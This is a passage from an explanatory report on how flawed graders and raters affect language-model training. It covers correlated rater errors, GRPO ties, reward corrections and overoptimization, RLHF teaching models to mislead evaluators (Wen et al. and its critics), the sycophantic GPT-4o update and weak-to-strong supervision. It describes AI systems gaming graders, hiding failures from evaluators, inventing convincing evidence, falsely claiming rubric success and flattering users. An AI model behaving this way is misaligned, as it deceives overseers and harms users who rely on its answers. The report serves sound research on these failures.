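| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model learned hardly anything when the gap was zero, and it lost nearly all its ability when the gap was slightly negative. It learned something even from a grader that rejected 70% of correct programs.

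Rad and colleagues also argue that as long as the gap is positive, random errors affect how fast a model learns but not where it ends up. A grader with a gap of 0.5 would need about twice as many training steps as a perfect one. Their theory predicts this, but their runs stopped after 1,410 steps and so don't show where the models would have ended up.

Extra training may not always make up for a poor grader. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* trained two small models on math problems with random grading errors and had them write more answers per problem. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, means training against automatic checks.) Returns diminished sharply, and the accuracy gap remained. This is only a partial test, because writing more answers per problem isn't the same as training for more steps. But El Mansouri and colleagues give a theoretical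 reason to expect a lasting loss. Developers often penalize a model for moving too far from where it started. A noisy grader weakens the push to improve but not the penalty, so the model settles at a lower accuracy. Rad and colleagues trained without that penalty.

The studies' results also differ on which errors are worse. At the same gap of 0.3, accepting wrong programs did more harm in the Python experiment than rejecting correct ones. In the math experiment, rejecting correct answers did harm faster.

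A single pair of rates can also combine very different abilities. Of the reviewer's 20 faulty patches, perhaps 4 have obvious bugs that she always rejects, and 16 have double charges that she approves 95% of the time, the same rate as for sound patches. She therefore approves about 15 of the 20, or 75%. Her overall gap is 0.2, but it is 0.95 for the obvious bugs and zero for the double charges. The model would quickly learn to avoid obvious bugs but would learn nothing about double charges.

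### What more labels can fix

If raters' errors are independent, averaging n ratings shrinks the spread of the error from σ to σ/√n. Raters who have similar training, read the same instructions and see the same tidy comments will often make the same mistakes, though. Let ρ be the correlation between any two raters' errors. Then n raters are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ and never passes it.

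| Correlation between raters' errors | 10 raters are worth | 100 raters are worth | Any number is worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

For the earlier pair of patches, which differ by 0.2σ, about 210 independent votes would be enough to reliably identify the better one. But if raters' errors have a correlation of 0.2, even an unlimited panel would pick the better patch only 62% of the time. Expanding the panel from 5 raters to 100 would be mostly a waste of money.

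How much a shared error matters for training depends on whether it repeats across patches. An odd function name might mislead every rater about one patch, but other patches will have different oddities, and a reward model trained on many patches can average these out. In that case, a developer would do better to buy votes on new pairs than more votes on old ones. But if long comments mislead every rater about every patch, votes on new pairs will contain the same error. The same problem limited the gain from pooling the judgments of Goldberg's psychologists.

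Developers can also weight votes by their likely reliability. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes adjusting the Bradley–Terry model for how well each annotator's feedback is likely to match what the annotator really values. In a test with feedback likely to be unreliable, the adjusted models gave more weight to qualities such as factual accuracy than existing methods did. In Thurstone's terms, this resembles giving each rater their own σ. It can make better use of the few raters who notice something most raters miss, if the developer can identify them.

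No weighting helps if evaluators don't notice the difference in quality. Two outputs that look identical to an evaluator get the same expected reward at any sample size, because her verdict can depend only on what she sees. The two payment patches may have different average ratings by chance after ten labels, but after ten thousand the averages will be almost equal. Collecting more labels therefore reinforces the reward model's error of scoring the patches as equally good.

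The Δ in Thurstone's formula is the difference in quality that the rater perceives. Enough ratings will eventually reveal any Δ above zero, but the double charge may be a 50-point difference in true quality and still a difference of zero to someone who reads the code for ten minutes. Adding more readers doesn't change Δ, but giving the rater a test that cuts the connection does.

### How much information the labels carry

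Information theory has a general version of this argument, called the data-processing inequality. Suppose an output's quality affects what the evaluator perceives, and her labels depend on quality only through what she perceives. Then

I(quality; labels) ≤ I(quality; perception)

I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If half of all patches are faulty, learning for certain whether a patch is sound provides one bit. A verdict from the reviewer with the 95% and 75% rates provides about 0.06 bits. Several reviewers with independent errors can provide more together, but never more than the information in everything they observed about the patch. On the double charge, the verdicts provide zero bits, no matter how many are collected.

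The inequality also applies to any later processing of the labels. Averaging them, filtering them or fitting a more sophisticated model to them can't add information about quality that the labels didn't contain. New information must come from another source, such as a test, a customer complaint or what was already in the reward model.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a similar limit for automatic graders. It imagines two worlds, one where every answer the grader accepts is correct and one where some accepted answers are wrong. The grader gives the same verdicts in both, so training is identical, and so is the record of every prompt, answer, verdict and change to the model. Anyone who has only that record can't tell which world they are in.

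Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't solve the problem, because the record still doesn't show which ones. Moya and colleagues also show that no automatic adjustment based on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking the loss of correct answers, because any change that suppresses the errors in one possible world suppresses the correct answers in another. Audits overcome this limit by establishing whether particular accepted answers are correct. Each finding rules out every possible world that contradicts it.

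These results concern guarantees, so they require a method to work in every world that fits the grader's verdicts, including absurd ones in which the customer wanted to be charged twice. Someone who knows about payments can rule out most of those worlds without an audit.

The same is true of the model in training. The data-processing inequality limits only the information that the labels carry. The labels can't teach a model that the sound patch is better, but a capable model might already know this, and the inequality doesn't determine whether training on flawed labels can draw on that knowledge.

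### When every output gets the same score

Some popular training methods make the cost of a tie easy to see. In group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same prompt and a grader scores each of them. Training then calculates an "advantage" for each answer:

advantage = (answer's score − group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a reviewer approves six patches out of eight, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each approved patch gets an advantage of 0.58 and each rejected one gets −1.73. If she approves all eight, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

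If 80% of patches are sound and the patches are independent, a perfect grader approves all eight in a group about 17% of the time. The reviewer, who approves 91% of all patches, does so about 47% of the time, so nearly half the groups provide no training signal. Suppose the model then stops making the obvious bugs and produces only sound patches and ones that cause double charges, and she approves 95% of each. Then 66% of groups are ties, and the other 34% change the model only in response to her random rejections.

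In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this kind of stall. They trained two small models to add and subtract long decimal numbers. With a grader that made random errors, the models learned more slowly but ended up about as accurate as with a perfect grader. Another grader accepted any answer close enough to the right one. Within about 50 steps, the models had become as precise as this grader could detect, and nearly all their wrong answers passed. With almost every answer earning full marks, accuracy stopped rising well below the level reached with a perfect grader.

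Occasional use of a better grader mostly fixed this. When Egashira and colleagues used the perfect grader for one step in ten, the models again approached the accuracy they would have reached with it throughout, but took longer. By then the coarse grader was giving every answer full marks, so it no longer affected what the models learned, and the few exact judgments could guide them. This fix depended on the coarse grader's errors being fairly harmless. When the errors instead rewarded a bad habit, using the perfect grader for one step in ten wasn't enough to save the training.

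Scores can be uninformative even when they aren't identical. *CogEvol* (2026) describes a system that generates slides and interactive web pages for school lessons, with AI judges supplying much of the reward. The judges gave marks out of five, but their instructions didn't define an ordinary page or a good one, and the marks clustered near the top. Across 500 pages generated by the larger of two models before its reinforcement learning, scientific correctness averaged 4.88, and 91% of pages got a 5. The overall score averaged above 0.84 out of 1, with nearly all pages in a narrow band.

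The developers rewrote the judges' instructions to describe what each score means. The average for scientific correctness fell to 3.54, and only 3% of pages got a 5. To check that the judges weren't simply being harsher, the developers compared the judges' scores with human ratings of 128 pages. The rank correlation, which measures how similarly two sets of scores order the pages, rose from 0.67 to 0.74.

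That check matters because a narrow range does no harm by itself. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a judge that scored between 0.84 and 0.94 as precisely as another scored between 0 and 1 would produce the same advantages. Compression does harm when it turns real differences into ties, or when it shrinks those differences but not the judge's random errors. In the second case, dividing by a tiny standard deviation amplifies the errors along with the differences.

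The ranking improved moderately, and the old instructions had evidently preserved some of the information. The 128 pages came from a weak model and a strong one and covered eight prompts, so some of the agreement may reflect easy comparisons. GRPO needs the judge to rank eight pages that one model wrote for one prompt, which is probably harder. The comparison also measured only the judges' scores, not how well a model learned from each set of instructions.

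Resolution can fall even when the judge stays the same. While training their model on slides, the *CogEvol* developers took all the written briefs from a single source to tidy the data. The briefs were so uniform in style that the eight slides in each group got similar scores. The advantages shrank toward zero, and within 200 steps the model was worse than before this stage of training. Bringing back briefs from several sources solved the problem.

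The developers also added small random amounts to the advantages, so that tied groups would still change the model, though in a random direction. Another method, described in *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026), monitors how often groups produce no useful signal and adds artificial reward samples when that happens. But these samples can't supply information the judge failed to see, such as which of eight patches charges customers twice.

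### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who has measured a grader's error rates can adjust the rewards to be right on average:

corrected reward = (verdict − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The verdict is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. With the reviewer's rates, an approved patch gets (1 − 0.75) / 0.2 = 1.25 and a rejected one gets (0 − 0.75) / 0.2 = −3.75. On average, a sound patch gets 0.95 × 1.25 − 0.05 × 3.75 = 1 and a faulty patch gets 0.75 × 1.25 − 0.25 × 3.75 = 0, the same rewards a perfect grader would have given. But the reward from a single verdict is much noisier, because a pass and a fail are 5 points apart instead of 1. As the gap between the rates shrinks, the corrected rewards grow without limit, and when the gap is zero the formula is undefined.

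Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, used this correction to train an AI model that operates ordinary computer programs by clicking and typing. Another AI model looked at the final screenshot and judged whether the task was done. The researchers wrote 7,560 tasks for macOS, Windows and Linux and set aside a third of them to measure how often this judge was wrong. They then trained a separate version of the model for each operating system and tested it on existing sets of tasks:

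| Test | Before training | Trained on raw verdicts | Trained on corrected rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| OSWorld (Linux) | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

Training on the corrected rewards gave an average gain of 12.6 percentage points over the untrained model and 5.1 over training on the raw verdicts. The imperfect judge was therefore useful even without the correction.

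The reason the correction helped is less clear. For a given pair of error rates, it only shifts and stretches the reward. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that, on average, this shouldn't change what their kind of training method favors, although it can affect stability in practice. Egashira and colleagues describe a similar correction by other researchers as effectively a change in the learning rate (the size of each training step). The correction could do more when one model is trained on all three operating systems, because the judge's error rates differ between systems and adjusting for them changes the balance between systems. But it added only 1.6 points on average in that case. The larger gains may come from bigger training steps or from chance, since the results have no error bars.

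GRPO subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which El Mansouri and colleagues show cancels the simple correction completely. They therefore divide by an estimate of how much the true scores vary, instead of by the spread of the observed scores. In one test on grade-school math problems, accuracy was 76.5% without any correction, 72.8% with the simple correction alone, and 79.1% with the full method. By their own argument, the first two should have matched. Since they ended almost four points apart, a gain of two or three points is hard to interpret. Their largest gain on math, from 52.5% to 59.2%, is more convincing. On programming problems, where the grader accepted 53% of wrong answers, the gains were 1.5 points for one model and 0.1 for another.

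Measuring the error rates also gets harder as graders get worse. El Mansouri and colleagues show that the number of checked answers sufficient to estimate the gap to a given accuracy grows with the inverse square of the gap. For the reviewer with a gap of 0.2, guaranteeing an estimate within 10% of the truth, with 95% confidence, would take about 22,000 correct patches and as many faulty ones. This bound is cautious, and fewer would often be enough. Their own experiments used about 1,500 answers and accepted a guarantee of accuracy within roughly 18% to 24%.

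The researchers made half of those 1,500 answers wrong by changing numbers in correct ones. A grader may catch these planted mistakes more or less often than a model's own mistakes. The error rates can also change during training. Sumyk and Kosovan assume that their judge's error rates stay roughly fixed, but they note that the judge may be wrong more or less often in the new situations the model reaches as it improves. Measuring the rates again during training would help, if somebody can still establish the right answers.

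Even accurate rates are averages over everything the grader saw. The correction raises the reviewer's reward from 1 to 1.25 for both approved patches, the sound one and the one that charges customers twice.

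## What does a model learn from a rater who misses subtle errors?

The formula for pass-or-fail grading treats all wrong outputs alike, but raters catch some errors much more often than others. Suppose a rater accepts 90% of correct outputs, 30% of plainly wrong ones and 85% of subtly wrong ones, and the model gets one point for each accepted output. Replacing a plainly wrong output with a correct one gains 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 points on average, while replacing it with a subtly wrong one gains 0.85 − 0.30 = 0.55. The model therefore gains 92% as much from making a plain error subtle as from fixing it, and fixing an error that is already subtle gains only 0.05 points.

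### Fixing and disguising

Correct answers still get the highest ratings, so a model that could write them as easily as other answers would learn to write them. But training can reinforce only answers the model already produces sometimes, and a hard task usually has more nearly right answers than right ones.

Suppose 2% of a model's first attempts at a task are correct, 18% are subtly wrong and 80% are plainly wrong, and the average reward is 0.41. A typical training step pushes the model toward each kind of output in proportion to its frequency times how far its reward is above average. That product is 0.02 × 0.49, or about 0.01, for correct answers and 0.18 × 0.44, or about 0.08, for subtle errors. The first step therefore pushes the model about eight times as hard toward subtle errors as toward correct answers.

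With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal result of training has a simple form:

new share of each kind of output ∝ starting share × exp(β × reward)

β is larger when the penalty is weaker, so it measures how hard the training pushes for reward.

| β | Correct | Subtly wrong | Plainly wrong | Share of all outputs the rater accepts | Share of wrong outputs the rater accepts |
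|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 2% | 18% | 80% | 41% | 40% |
| 3 | 7% | 50% | 43% | 62% | 60% |
| 10 | 15% | 83% | 2% | 85% | 84% |
| 50 | 58% | 42% | 0% | 88% | 85% |

At β = 10, the rater accepts twice as many outputs as before, but 84% of the ones she accepts are wrong. Her false-positive rate has also doubled, only because the mix of outputs has changed. She still judges each kind of output exactly as she did at the start. Moya and colleagues similarly point out that, with automatic graders, a rising reward can hide a growing share of wrong answers that the grader accepts.

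With enough pressure, correct answers come to dominate in this example. But the approval rate rises by only three percentage points between β = 10 and β = 50, so developers who watch approval would see little reason to continue. The 0.05 advantage could also easily reverse. If the rater accepted 91% of subtly wrong patches because they had slightly tidier comments, more training would make correct answers rarer relative to subtle errors.

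The outcome depends heavily on whether correct answers or subtle errors are easier to produce. If the model had started with 18% correct answers and 2% subtle errors, the same rater and pressure (β = 10) would have made it correct 93% of the time. Neither outcome requires the model to intend to deceive.

### When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a general theory for evaluators who can't see everything an AI system does. In the paper's main example, an AI agent installs software on a user's computer, and the evaluator sees only the log. The agent can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log.

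Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a working installation is worth 6 points and a skipped one is worth 0. A failure with a visible error is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because the user doesn't know that anything needs repair. The installation works half the time, and a success produces the same log whether or not the agent suppresses errors.

When the log contains no message about the software, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. If she thinks there is a one-in-three chance of a hidden failure, the empty log looks worth −2 to her, which is better than a visible error at −4. Suppressing errors then looks worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−2) = 2 points on average, but is actually worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−6) = 0. Leaving errors visible is worth 1, and she values it correctly. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to suppress errors, unless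 she puts the chance of a hidden failure above two in three.

Lang and colleagues define two averages. The overestimation error is how much better outcomes look than they are, counting only the outcomes that look too good. The underestimation error is how much worse they look, counting only those that look too bad. It follows that

how good the behavior looks − how good it is = overestimation error − underestimation error

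If the behavior that looks best differs from the behavior that is best, it looks better but is worse, so the left side of the equation is larger for it. The right side must then be larger too, which means more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. This is the core of the theorem, which assumes that a given outcome always produces the same observations.

In the first result, "deceptive inflation", the behavior looks better partly because the evaluator overestimates it more. In the second, "overjustification", the agent gives up some real value to avoid looking worse than it is. An example is a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour a week and spends the whole hour detailing the past week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

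In a second installation task, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the agent can turn on a long, detailed log that the user would prefer not to read. An evaluator who is too suspicious of silence teaches the agent to produce the log, while one who too readily takes silence as a sign of success teaches it to skip the installation.

The theory makes favorable assumptions about the evaluator: her values never change, her choices follow her beliefs according to the standard formula, and she makes an unlimited number of comparisons. So the failures come entirely from what she can't see. They also affect methods that train a model directly on people's choices without a separate reward model.

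### When it helps to model the evaluator's beliefs

Part of the problem is that standard RLHF treats the evaluator's choices as if she had seen everything. If developers knew what she believed when she saw each log, they could look for a reward function that explains her choices given those beliefs. They would then treat the −2 she assigns to an empty log as evidence about a mixture of skipped installations and hidden failures.

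Lang and colleagues prove that this recovers what the evaluator really wants in some cases but not others. It works in the task with the detailed log, where her choices and beliefs together determine what she wants. In the task with hidden errors, a success looks the same to her whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Her choices therefore reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. A reward function that gives an enormous bonus for succeeding with errors suppressed, and correspondingly less for succeeding without suppressing them, fits her choices just as well, and an agent trained on it would suppress errors.

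In four small simulated cases, standard RLHF chose the wrong behavior every time, while the version that accounted for the rater's beliefs chose the right one in three. The paper attributes one of those three successes to luck, since the theory allowed more than one answer there.

The simulated evaluator's beliefs were known exactly, but real people's beliefs vary and rarely cover everything an agent might have done. This is one reason Lang and Forré's later model includes only the features a person cares about. When the evaluator's choices fit only one possible reward, small mistakes about her beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred reward. But a developer who knew exactly what the payment reviewer believes about retries would probably also know about the double charge, and could tell her about it.

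### Pushing too hard on a reward model

Reward models can go wrong even when the labels are perfect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this happens in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimized a language model against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

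The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimized model has moved from where it started. When the language model wrote n answers and the small reward model picked its favorite, the gold score followed

gold score = d × (a − b × d)

With reinforcement learning, the score followed d × (a − b × log d). The constants a and b depend on the reward model, and larger reward models had a smaller b, so the decline was weaker. In the first formula, the score peaks at d = a/(2b), and the gain is gone by d = a/b. Gao and colleagues chose that formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

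Gao and colleagues think the fall in the gold score comes mostly from outputs unlike those in the training data. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better and then apply that rule to extremely long ones. Random error can't easily explain the fall. If the small model's score were the gold score plus ordinary independent noise, optimizing harder would partly select for noise, but the gold score would still rise.

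As in the earlier Atari experiment, new labels can correct such mistakes. But the gold model can't be wrong in this experiment, because its scores define what is good. Gao and colleagues say their setup doesn't capture raters who choose an output that only appears to match what they want. When raters are fooled, new labels from the same raters don't help, and the score developers measure might never fall.

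*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the second formula also fits methods with no separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. Correcting for answer length didn't solve the problem in these experiments and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their theory, the largest possible gain is roughly

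gain ≈ σ × √(2 × min(K, log M))

Here σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, M is the number of comparisons, and K is how far training may move the model, measured as KL divergence. When the number of comparisons limits the gain, doubling the gain requires quadrupling log M, so a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain followed this curve closely, though for the smallest reward models a plain logarithm fit about equally well. The labels again came from a large reward model, so this slow growth appears even when the labeler misses nothing.

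### An experiment with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether RLHF makes models more convincing to people but no more correct. Real people judged the results, unlike in the reward-model experiments.

In one task, the model answered questions about passages from QuALITY, a reading test whose texts average about 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often words). It had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. In the other task, it wrote programs to solve problems from APPS, a collection with an average of 34 tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of its problem's tests.

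The researchers trained small models with three rewards:

- For the questions, a "task-specific" reward model learned from people's judgments of similar arguments.
- Also for the questions, a "general" reward model learned from the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI answers.
- For the programs, the model earned a point if its program passed the two simplest tests. The researchers chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, nearly as high as the evaluators' correlation with each other (0.63).

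Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then judged the answers. They had the passage and three minutes per question. Ten students experienced in Python judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The researchers had dropped ten candidates from each group during training for reasons such as carelessness or blind agreement with the model. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. Each group judged both models' outputs on 250 questions or problems.

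| Reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | False-positive rate, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed in any of the three. Wen and colleagues calculated the false-positive rates only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, to keep the comparison fair. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% evaluators would have had by flipping a coin.

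The evaluators put in at least as much effort as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after, and they spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for at least 71% of evaluators in each setup, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people.

After RLHF, the models' outputs differed in ways that fit the rewards. The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training, but afterward its evidence was more convincing and it stopped contradicting itself. The programming model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic after training, so evaluators relied on running tests instead of reading the code, and the programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed 26.8% of the full set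 of tests and the one written before passed 58.3%, but the earlier program failed the evaluator's first test.

Models trained on true correctness instead became more correct and misled evaluators much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning alone, caused the problem. The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method was nearly perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but hardly better than chance on this one.

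### What the critics found

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) began as an attempt to build on this work. Chandna et al. reran the question-answering experiment with the general reward model, without the human evaluators, and again found that the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But each of their trained models chose a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The original researchers' published starting model already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

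The code cut each story off after a few hundred tokens before passing it to the model. GPT-4o judged that the shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the questions in 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples. The reward models received none of the story, only an argument about it, so they could reward plausibility but couldn't check whether the answer was right.

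Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both models. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, had the model reason before it answered, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

The corrected run changed several things, so they did another that kept the new model and instructions but removed the full stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows how much the stories mattered. But reward hacking, which they define as reward rising while accuracy falls, did not occur even with the full stories missing. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the missing information entirely explains the original reward hacking. The new model or the new instructions must have contributed, and they didn't test which.

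They also didn't repeat the human study or rerun the task-specific reward model, which produced the rise from 41.0% to 65.1%. That model was also missing the story, and they see no reason to expect it to be immune. For the programming task, they found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could encourage dense, unreadable code. They didn't retrain that model either, but would be "somewhat surprised" if these limits explained most of the effect. Each corrected run took about three days on eight expensive processors, and they had an academic budget.

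The original researchers replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. They argued that a person with little time can't check a long text for every answer, so a reward model without the text simulates a realistic rater. They hadn't instructed or trained the model to deceive anyone, and they considered its success at misleading human evaluators unintended because those people differed so much from the reward models. They also said that cutting off long inputs is common in popular training software, especially outside the richest companies.

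This is a reasonable defense of the reward model, although the paper described a standard RLHF pipeline and didn't mention the missing stories. It is less convincing for the model in training. Hurried raters are realistic, but a developer who wants correct answers about a story would normally let the model read it. In terms of the earlier calculation, cutting the stories made errors nearly impossible to fix but just as easy to disguise. Correctness rose in the run that rewarded correct answers, so if that run used the same shortened stories, fixing errors was at least sometimes possible.

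Together, the two studies suggest that when a model has little chance of being right and its reward is computed without access to the evidence, training can produce arguments that mislead people. This can happen even when people have the evidence and three minutes to use it. The same kind of training can make the model much more accurate if it can find the right answer and the reward model is given the text. The original percentages shouldn't be used to estimate how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. The corrected run doesn't show whether the improved model would mislead people, because no one tested its wrong answers on them. The programming result has held up better so far, but ten evaluators and one small model are limited evidence for a general rule.

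### Other training runs

Other experiments, with different graders, have also found that reward and true quality diverge. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On a set of marketplace tasks, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers measured, including unverified claims and "paltering" (misleading someone with technically true statements).

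Many developers now use AI judges that score answers against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training with a weak judge and a strong one on medical and science questions. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a reference panel on 76–82% of verdicts, and the strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, on 92%. The strong judge's errors were harder to exploit. Even so, throughout training, the model newly earned credit for some rubric items that the panel said it hadn't met.

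During reinforcement learning in *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model increasingly stated that its answer satisfied the rubric, even when the answer lacked the derivation or explanation the rubric asked for. The AI judge could give such answers high scores. The calculation predicts this kind of shortcut, because writing one sentence that claims success is far easier than writing a derivation. To measure the shortcut's effect, the researchers had an AI judge regrade the suspicious answers with instructions to ignore such claims and quote the text that met each requirement.

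### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case in a widely used product is a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

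OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on whether users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company didn't publish an experiment that separated their effects.

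Before release, the update generally did well on automatic evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh the testers' vague unease against the good results. It released the update and later said that this had been the wrong call.

The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because both depended on what users liked, so a model that had learned to please people too much would score well on both. Users know at once whether an answer pleased them, but they often can't tell whether it encouraged a bad decision, and they may never connect the consequences with the conversation. The expert testers judged by a different standard, so their doubts provided information that the user trial couldn't.

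OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioral problems block a release even when the evidence is a matter of judgment. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for users' feedback has misled users in practice. Their doubts are about RLHF with paid annotators, who have instructions to follow and less personal stake in being told they are right.

### Goblins

A rater can also miss a flaw because she sees only one output at a time, as a case from OpenAI shows. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and similar creatures far more often. Use of "goblin" rose by 175% after that model's release, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, where a reward meant for good answers accidentally favored metaphors about creatures. That personality produced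 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other styles.

Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes OpenAI as saying that one "little goblin" in an answer "could be harmless, even charming". A careful rater wouldn't have been wrong to approve that answer. The flaw was how often goblins appeared, and finding it required counting the word across many responses, so giving the rater more time with each answer wouldn't have helped.

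OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. The article also reports that GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4 had, although it never offered the Nerdy personality.

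## Can a strong model learn more than its weaker supervisor can perceive?

A model that has read a lot of code may already know why charging a customer twice is a bug, even if its reviewer never notices such bugs. Her judgments of other patches might be enough to get the model to use that knowledge. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because the knowledge would come from the model's earlier training and not from her labels.

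### Small models supervising large ones

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, looked for this effect at OpenAI. They wanted to know what happens when people supervise models more capable than themselves. No such models existed for their tasks, so they put a small model in the person's place. For each task, they did the following:

1. They trained a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct answers and had it label new examples.
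2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those weak labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy, the strong ceiling, shows what the large model can do with perfect supervision.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (strong ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student is right 75% of the time, and the ceiling is 80%, then the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the errors in the labels did not lower its accuracy.

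A strong model can be more accurate than the labels it is trained on because the labels only have to indicate which of its existing abilities to use. A few hundred film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative", some of them wrongly, may be enough to show a large model that the task is to judge whether the critic liked the film. The large model can then use its own understanding of irony, which the small model that wrote the labels may lack.

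Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. On 22 language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, the share recovered ranged from almost zero with the smallest supervisors to above 40% when student and supervisor were close in size.

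The worst results came from predicting which of several ChatGPT answers people preferred, the task closest to RLHF. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. The "correct" labels were people's preferences, so even a PGR of 1 would only mean that the student had learned what human raters perceive.

Students have still beaten their supervisors in later work, though *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) notes that weak supervision typically recovers only part of the gap. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student that learned math from a small expert model rose from 38.9% to 54.4% on a science test, passing the expert's 51.8%. On a test of following instructions, where the expert was slightly worse than the student, the student's score fell from 26.3% to 25.9% after the same training, which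 could be chance.

### Random errors and blind spots

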